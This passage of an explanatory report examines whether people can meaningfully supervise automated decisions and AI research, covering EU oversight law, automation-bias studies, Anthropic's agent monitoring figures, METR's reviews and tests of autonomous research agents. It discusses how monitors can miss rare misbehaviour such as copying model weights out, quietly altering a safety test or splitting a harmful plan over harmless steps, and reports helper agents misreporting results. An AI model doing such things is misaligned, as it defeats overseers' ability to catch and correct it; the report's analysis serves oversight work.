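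The second answer is the strongest, because experiments support it. The evidence for the whole thesis is more mixed. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found weaker connections in brain activity among people who wrote essays with a language model. We can infer little from the essay study about whether someone would notice a dangerous command. It is also unclear whether supervision itself causes the damage. The Polish doctors' results fit a simpler explanation, that people lose a skill when they stop practising it. If so, a supervisor who still did some of the work unaided might stay competent for years.

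### What European law asks of a supervisor

European law has long tried to prevent purely symbolic supervision. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by having a person take part. EU guidelines therefore require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The consultation adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes oversight meaningful.

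Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Companies have to design these systems so that the people who supervise them can

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
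- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

When a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features, two people usually have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay it until 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The article would probably not have covered the Polish program, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote.

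Article 14 covers three of the five conditions for effective supervision: information, competence and the power to stop. It does not specify how much time supervisors must have or require that they be free of pressure to approve, and those two conditions failed most clearly in Poland. It also relies heavily on awareness. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) objects that current rules seem to assume people already have the judgement that supervision needs. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws neglect the quality of supervision and the supervisor's place in the wider organisation.

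Regulators have begun to specify what human oversight requires. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU authority, lists training, expertise, understandable systems and suitable motives among the conditions for effective supervision. Its checklist also covers whether an organisation has documented who is responsible for what. The law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies, since the difficult part is turning the legal concepts into a process that people can carry out and show to others.

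Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, doubts that better instructions would be enough. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policy documents from around the world expect of people with what experiments show people can do. He concludes that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies promise. The policies may even do harm, because a government can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. People then examine the algorithm less closely, and the official can be blamed if something goes wrong.

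The experiment reported by Oxford Law Blogs supports part of Green's argument. Participants were more willing to use automated recommendations when a person could adjust them, although the adjustments did not make the decisions more accurate. In Poland, however, the clerks' right to make changes did not protect the program from auditors, campaigners or judges. Green's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that human approval can hide a system's flaws than as a prediction that nobody will look for them. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm, and show evidence that people can supervise it, before they use it.

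### When people do catch errors

A study of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the best evidence that supervisors can do better. Staff who answer calls there about possible abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a while, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. The staff did not know about the fault, but they followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute connects this success with the staff's freedom to consider other information and override the score. It adds that this works better when people have learned to make the decisions without a machine.

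Many of the Polish clerks had that experience too, since before 2014 they had decided for themselves who got help. Experience is evidently not enough if a clerk has five minutes and a warning on the screen. The staff in Pennsylvania also heard the caller's account, which included information missing from the score. Polish clerks learned a good deal from the interview as well, but had to fit it into the program's categories.

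People can also contribute when the machine is more accurate than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater that could search the web did the same and gave a confidence level based on how often it reached the same verdict in 50 attempts. The researchers then let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the other 280 to people.

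| Who decides | Correct on all 1,918 sentences | Correct on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, but people also see evidence the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone because they found different sentences difficult. The result also depended on what people saw. When the researchers showed them the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85 percent of the time if the AI was right, compared with 71 percent without help. If the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the AI might mislead them. This casts doubt on Article 14's reliance on awareness. When people saw only search results and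 quotations from web pages, they did better than without help if the AI was right, and no worse if it was wrong.

This arrangement may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made participants less accurate. Dividing the work was still better than using the AI alone, but the best way to help people had changed as they improved, and would presumably change again as the AI improved.

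The arrangement also leaves most of the work without human supervision. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that it decided with confidence and that people would never have seen. This may be a good trade-off for checking facts, but people would need to check those confident decisions to catch an AI system that is confidently wrong or trying to deceive them. Jain and colleagues give the risk of deception as a reason not to rely fully on AI raters.

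### From job centres to AI laboratories

Researchers who supervise AI research differ from the Polish clerks in ways that should make them better supervisors. They know the subject, and their employers pay them for their judgement. A decision to release a new model can take weeks and involve many people, whereas a clerk decided alone in minutes. The Polish findings are therefore a poor guide to how a laboratory makes its few largest decisions.

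Studies of people who approve machines' decisions are a better guide to the small approvals in AI development than to the large ones. A researcher who approves an agent's requests all day has a job much like that of a clerk who approves a machine's decisions. Both handle too many cases, in which errors are rare, and both have a reason to keep things moving. Agents at AI companies already take far more actions than their users could read. Small approvals also affect the large ones. If nobody looked closely at the hundred experiments behind a proposed release, the people who spend weeks reviewing the release will be in the same position as a manager who has only a four-page summary to go on.

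Expertise will help, though probably less than one might hope. The most experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions about the kind of images they had studied for years. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts rely too much on AI when they work just outside their own field, as when a skilled programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. An AI system that keeps producing new methods would often put its supervisors in that position, even if they had helped to found the field.

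Failing supervision would also be harder to detect. In the experiments on mammograms and factual claims, the researchers knew the right answers and could count what people missed. In AI research, it may take months to learn whether an idea was good or a safety test measured the right thing. A laboratory could record how often its staff rejected an agent's proposals, but a low rate would be as ambiguous as it was in Poland.

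Today's AI researchers, like the staff in Pennsylvania, learned their work before machines could do it. Their successors may not have that advantage, because companies are giving machines the kind of coding and analysis that junior researchers used to practise on. How much this matters depends on how long people have to keep supervising. If AI research changes as fast as some forecasters expect, most supervisors in the decisive years will have trained before the change, and lack of time will be a more serious problem than lack of skill.

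Outside institutions corrected the Polish system when its clerks did not, but they would also have less time to correct a self-improving one. The courts and auditors needed five years to deal with a questionnaire that hardly changed and that anyone could understand once it was public. If a company released a new model every few months, judges who took that long would be ruling on a system that had already been replaced many times.

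## How far Anthropic's research is automated and who supervises it

Anthropic is one of the few AI companies where outsiders can compare how much of its research is done by AI with how closely people supervise that work. In 2026 the company published figures on both, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying it from the inside. Most of the figures come from the company itself, and Claude did some of the measuring.

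### From writing code to reviewing it

Until early 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In February 2025, the company released a preview of Claude Code, its tool for programming with AI agents. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

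Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. A model may take 300 lines to do what a careful engineer would do in 100. Quantity still matters for supervision, though, because somebody has to read the code regardless of its quality. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take an entire eight-hour working day.

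Engineers at Anthropic went from writing code to directing Claude and reviewing its code, and then found that they could not review fast enough. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. A copy of Claude now also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged.

Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real improvement. But the test could not show whether engineers read a change less carefully once they know Claude has checked it. If they start to skim, the company may be relying on little more than Claude's review, and Claude wrote most of the code being reviewed.

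The rate at which staff correct Claude mid-task, by redirecting it or taking over, also fell steadily for a year. Its success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. Better work by Claude probably explains most of both changes. But approval fatigue would also reduce the number of corrections, and the Claude model that scores the sessions looks for tasks that the agent clearly completed without any. A task would count as a success if both the user and the scoring model missed a mistake in it.

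A supervisor can sometimes judge the result without reading the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The engineer could see that the errors had nearly stopped without studying every fix, although one of the fixes might have broken something that nobody was measuring. A new model's safety is much harder to measure.

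### How Anthropic arrived at 26 percent

Code is only part of AI research, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index of how much of the work Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models. It sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did. A separate Claude model used the findings to rate each kind of task on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

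Anthropic measured Claude as leading about 26 percent of the work in August (AL4 on the scale), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, meaning that AI at least collaborated on it. None of the measured work was at AL5, full autonomy.

The jump from under 1 to 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold. AL3 covers a wide range of tasks, from those in which an engineer makes every decision to those in which she makes only a few. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in the spring, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved them all into AL4 within months. Tasks could move from AL4 to AL5 in the same way, so the share of zero in August is not much of a guide to the share next summer.

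Having Claude rate Claude is practical because few people would want to read 15,000 task descriptions. But the investigator and the judge may share a mistaken idea of what Claude can do, and it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the figure. One person could check the ratings in about five working weeks, spending half an hour on each of the 378 detailed categories. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), and the trend should be more informative than any single figure. However, if each edition uses the newest Claude as the judge, some of the change between editions may come from the new judge.

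The index also can't show whether human approval at AL4 is an effective check. A task would be rated AL4 whether an engineer spent a morning testing Claude's proposed fix or approved it after a glance, and the records would look much the same. Finding out which is more common requires looking at how people supervise the agents.

### A billion decisions in a month

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. One automatic system checks what an agent is about to do and steps in if the action looks dangerous. Another reviews transcripts, the records of what agents have done, and selects some for a closer look. IT之家 gives the following figures.

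| | Number | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by agents | More than 1 billion in August | Automatic monitor, before the action |
| Actions blocked | 1 in 47,000, or about 21,000 in August | The same monitor |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week | Second automatic monitor |
| Transcripts passed to people | About 50 a week | Human reviewers |

People see more than these 50 transcripts, because the engineers who give agents their tasks also look at the results. But nobody could look at everything. Reviewing a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 2.8 million hours. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the job would occupy roughly 17,000 people for all of August. Ten seconds is enough to see that an agent deleted a file, but rarely enough to see whether it should have. The job would take more than half a million people if they spent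 about five minutes on each decision, as long as a Polish clerk had for each unemployed person.

Lermen argues from similar arithmetic that people can supervise automated research only if something condenses it for them. The thousand readers in his estimate could at first read only a ten-thousandth of the output. The world's computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the output grows at the same rate, the readers' share will fall to about a millionth within four years, even if the AI systems become no more efficient. People would then rely on summaries that leave out nearly everything, written by systems whose judgement they cannot check against the originals. He adds that readers tend to stop double-checking after the first few summaries prove accurate.

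Anthropic's figures support Lermen on the volume. They are less clear on what form the compression must take, because Anthropic's monitors mostly filter. A summary, like the four pages that the older model wrote for its manager, covers everything in somebody else's words, whereas a filter gives the reviewer a few complete transcripts and leaves out the rest. The reviewer can examine those few closely, and an agent can't explain away what they record. But if a monitor fails to recognise some kind of misbehaviour, transcripts that contain it will never be among the 50 that people read.

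The number 50 also depends partly on how many people a company employs. If Anthropic wanted a person to spend five minutes on every flagged transcript, it would need about 8,300 hours of work a week, or a little over 200 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. If the number of flagged transcripts grew as fast as computing capacity, the same policy would need about 25,000 reviewers after four years. People could therefore read many more transcripts than they do now, but at that rate of growth they would soon be unable to read every flagged one.

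One reply to Lermen is that supervisors can check samples, so a growing volume of decisions doesn't stop them from catching common faults. A match factory doesn't test every match, and the number it needs to test hardly depends on how many it makes. At ten seconds each, one person can read 3,000 decisions in a working day. If one decision in a thousand is bad, a random sample of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad decision, whether the agents made a million decisions or a trillion.

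Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If only 100 of August's billion decisions were bad, the same day's reading would have about a 0.03 percent chance of including one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, people would have to read 30 million decisions, which would take about 520 people a month. If only one decision were bad, they would have to read 950 million for the same chance. In Anthropic's research, one agent that copied a model's weights out of the building, or quietly altered a safety test, might matter more than all the ordinary bugs combined.

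Sampling also works only if readers recognise a bad decision, and the luggage-screening experiment suggests that they would miss a larger share when bad decisions are rare. An agent might also spread a harmful plan over a thousand steps, each harmless on its own. Sampling whole transcripts would help with that, but it would require much more reading.

Random samples would nevertheless be a good check on the monitors. If people regularly read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts that the monitors had passed as harmless, they would learn roughly how often the monitors miss something harmful. They cannot learn this from the 50 transcripts that the monitors ranked highest. Nor can they learn it from the block rate of 1 in 47,000, which could be low because agents hardly ever attempt anything dangerous or because the monitor misses most of their dangerous attempts.

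### How much faster the research goes

Supervisors have less time to notice and correct a mistake if the research is speeding up. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain from working with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with working without any AI. Anthropic found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

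Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was sceptical of the productivity figure and asked for basic information, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

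Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output if the quality of each line had not changed. A standard economic formula illustrates the reasoning. If coding accounts for a third of what goes into research, output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since Anthropic itself says that lines of code overstate the gain. Kwa disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but that no person besides him had.

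Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR measured the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

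The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the lower end of that interval, the last year brought as much progress as 18 months did at the older rate, and at the upper end, as much as nearly three years did.

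That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison somewhat misleading.

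The estimates measure different things, so they don't have to agree.

| What it measures | Estimate | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Staff's output by their own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Researchers' output, inferred by Kwa | More than 2 times | Assumes that the code is as good as before |
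| Speed of research engineering, spring 2026 | 1.6 times | An outsider's estimate, made before Mythos Preview |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, October 2026 | 1.9 times | Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |

The figures get smaller as the measure moves from writing code towards producing finished models, as one would expect if research needs more than code. METR's figure also includes the effects of causes other than AI, which METR thought had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. If the lower figure of 1.4 is nearer the truth and METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration still holds, AI has raised the pace to only about 1.3 times what it was.

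AP (2026) reported METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is a fair summary for a news story, but it omits that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks, on which AI tends to do best, and that most but not all of the METR staff involved made this judgement. Those details are in METR's report, but most of the material METR read is not public.

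### What METR could see, and when

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described each redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the evidence clearly supported one conclusion, readers could accept METR's word for it, but where experts might reasonably disagree, other experts would need to see it.

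In the spring, METR had been able to publish more. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents might operate without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports' different subjects may explain the contrast, but that difference is itself a problem for supervision. Evidence about what makes AI research faster becomes more useful to competitors as the gains grow, so a company has more reason to withhold it at the same time as outsiders have more reason to want it.

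Twice in 2026, METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that deals with automated research. In the February report, Anthropic argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey on how people used the model had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had framed it poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of it.

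METR accepted the report's conclusion but would probably have rejected it based on the report alone. It relied on other evidence that had accumulated since Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a whole field. The model was already in use when METR wrote its review, and for months nobody outside the company could have shown from the report alone that releasing it was safe.

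Anthropic responded to outside criticism, which affected the public report, if not the release. METR expected the company to revise the report, so it produced an updated review as well as the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report still depended substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

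In August, Anthropic's second report stated that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR saw a private version, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

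Nothing in the public version was false, but it would have given readers a more definite and more comfortable answer than Anthropic's own staff had. This is the kind of compression Lermen describes, except that people did it. It came to light because METR could compare the summary with the original, which the manager with her four pages could not do.

The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it applied to, which made it less useful as an early warning. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice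 the old rate, they would have improved as much in those sixteen weeks as they previously did in about seven months.

METR sees less when it works faster. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of a team that follows automated research. METR had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests, with access to the model's visible reasoning. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. This evaluation could in principle have affected the release. The more thorough investigation had eleven weeks and access to private documents, but the July models were already out of date when its report was finished.

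METR therefore meets some of the conditions for effective supervision much better than others. Its staff are competent, and they found a counting error and a misleading summary that few other outsiders could have found. METR takes no money from Anthropic for the work but needs its permission, and a company that disliked the results could be less willing to grant it again. METR has no power to stop a release, but it can change the minds of people who do, if they are willing to listen.

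Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has the authority to request an outside review of the risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and recommends that it do so next time. Reviewers who answered to the Trust would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose work they were reviewing.

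Toner and colleagues had complained that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" for information about automated research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, announced that the company would embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have about the same access as Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the 26 percent. Permanent evaluators could already know the company well when a new model was ready, so they would not have to choose between eleven weeks and ten days. They could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors had let through. However, access would still be voluntary, and a timely finding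 would delay a model only if Anthropic, or somebody with authority over it, decided to wait.

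## Tests of whether AI can do research without people

Anthropic's index measures how much research AI does while people still set the directions and judge the results, so it cannot show what would happen without them. In 2026 several groups tried to find out by giving AI agents a research problem to work on without human help. The agents did very well when people had decided in advance how to score the work, but badly when the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

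### Six days with an open question

Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere ran the most demanding of these experiments, which they call shadow evaluations (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave an AI agent the main question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

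The more common way to test AI on open-ended research is to submit its papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this method because reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

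Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The first, from a group that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The second, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from their training data, and nothing warns the user. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly.

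The agent for each question was Claude Opus 4.8, working through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools over long periods. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credit for experiments. It could start other agents, including one that saw only the finished paper and filled in the conference's review form. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The researchers who knew the answers rejected both papers.

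| | Paper on personality | Paper on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did better at the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed the graders. Before the results were known, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The collaborators predicted the research itself more accurately, giving the agents a median 30 percent chance of producing an acceptable paper.

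### Why the papers failed

The agents started with sensible ideas, which reminded the graders of their own early attempts, but gave them up too soon. The agent working on personality planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches to the alarm and ruled out all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It had more than 100 hours left, but spent them showing in detail that looking inside the model gave no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

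Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so whenever they rejected an idea too hastily, they moved on to a less interesting one. They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it listed the fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. It was also too lenient, usually rating a paper a "weak reject" when the human graders rejected it outright. One of the outside tools was even more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, so a manager who read only the reports might have overestimated the quality of the work.

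Supervising the agents from their papers was not much easier. The team found the first versions so hard to read that it asked the agents to rewrite them. Even after the rewrite, David Africa, who graded the paper on personality, found the writing hedged "to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found". Most supervisors would know less about the subject than he did.

The problem was that the agents could not tell whether their experiments were good enough to settle anything. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make a paper look better. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it. The agents also dropped attractive claims when their experiments did not support them.

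The team also ran a small exercise in self-improvement, giving Claude Fable 5 the records of earlier pilot runs and asking it to improve the agents' instructions and tools. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, the same mistake the agents had made, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

### How much two papers can show

Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents fail. If the collaborators were right that an agent had a 30 percent chance of success, and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49 percent of the time. Ten attempts would all fail only about 3 percent of the time. The scores are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

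The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The AI reviewers had no such stake and still raised many of the same objections, so it is unlikely that the graders were merely being unfair. The people who ran the study also had a stake in the result. They chose the questions and interpreted the records, and they state in the paper that some of them are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They published most of the material so that others could check it.

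Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, using OpenAI's own program for running agents. The model failed in much the same way, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost no money left for writing the paper. It did find real data that had changed over time, which Claude had mostly done without.

The study's age is a bigger limitation. It came out in August 2026, and Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model even then. Anthropic had restricted what Fable 5 could do in advanced AI research, so the team could not test that model's full abilities. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced much worse papers. This suggests that the results depend on how well the model reasons, and newer models reason better. The failures in August are therefore weak evidence of what the best models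 could do by December, but anyone with a willing research group and an unpublished paper can repeat the experiment.

### When people have fixed the score

Anthropic had reported a far better result in April, on a problem in AI safety. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In this kind of experiment, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

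share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reported that two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, recovered 97 percent. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the researchers' method would reach 64.6 percent and the agents' method 79.4 percent.

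The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long as the two researchers if each researcher worked a normal 40-hour week. The experiment therefore does not show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, which shows how much of their work a company can buy.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which probably explains much of the contrast with the shadow evaluations. After each experiment, an agent could see whether the score had risen. An agent designing an alarm had no such number for the quality of its paper, only reviews that it did not know how to weigh. With a fixed score, however, a method can suit the test better than the purpose behind it. Anthropic found that the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells.

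A test that Anthropic runs on every new model shows the same strength. Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not speed up as much.

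METR found a similar divide in November with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. In its post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

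The failure to design useful tests matters for supervision. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems write most of the tests meant to show whether their successor is safe. METR's result suggests that the models of November 2026 would have written bad tests if given that job, and that someone would have needed METR's expertise to notice.

### Choosing the next step

Research judgement also includes smaller decisions, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Anthropic tested Claude models on these decisions using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the session up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's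 choice was better.

| Moments | Model | Model's suggestion judged better |
|---|---|---|
| 129 in which the researcher went off course | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% |
| The same 129 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% |
| 127 in which the researcher chose well | Various Claude models | about 20% |

Anthropic selected these moments because the person had done badly, so the 64 percent doesn't show that the model generally makes better choices than researchers. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, and nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so almost any alternative might have looked attractive. Both models had this advantage, so the rise from 51 to 64 percent, or about 17 more of the 129 moments, is better evidence than either figure alone.

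A rough calculation shows how much the choice of moments matters. The model did better than the researchers in 64 percent of the moments when they went wrong and 20 percent of the moments when they chose well. If a laboratory always followed the model, the model's suggestions would beat the researchers' choices more than half the time only if the researchers went wrong in over two thirds of all moments. Researchers who go wrong less often can still use the model for a second opinion, provided they can tell when they need one, but they would lose many of their good decisions if they accepted every suggestion.

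In these sessions, a person still decided what to investigate. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that followed a set of written instructions, chose its own questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough for a conference workshop, or close to it, but not for the main programme, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. People still had some influence, because in development runs the kind of research the agent produced changed with the one or two sentences that set the general area.

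### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

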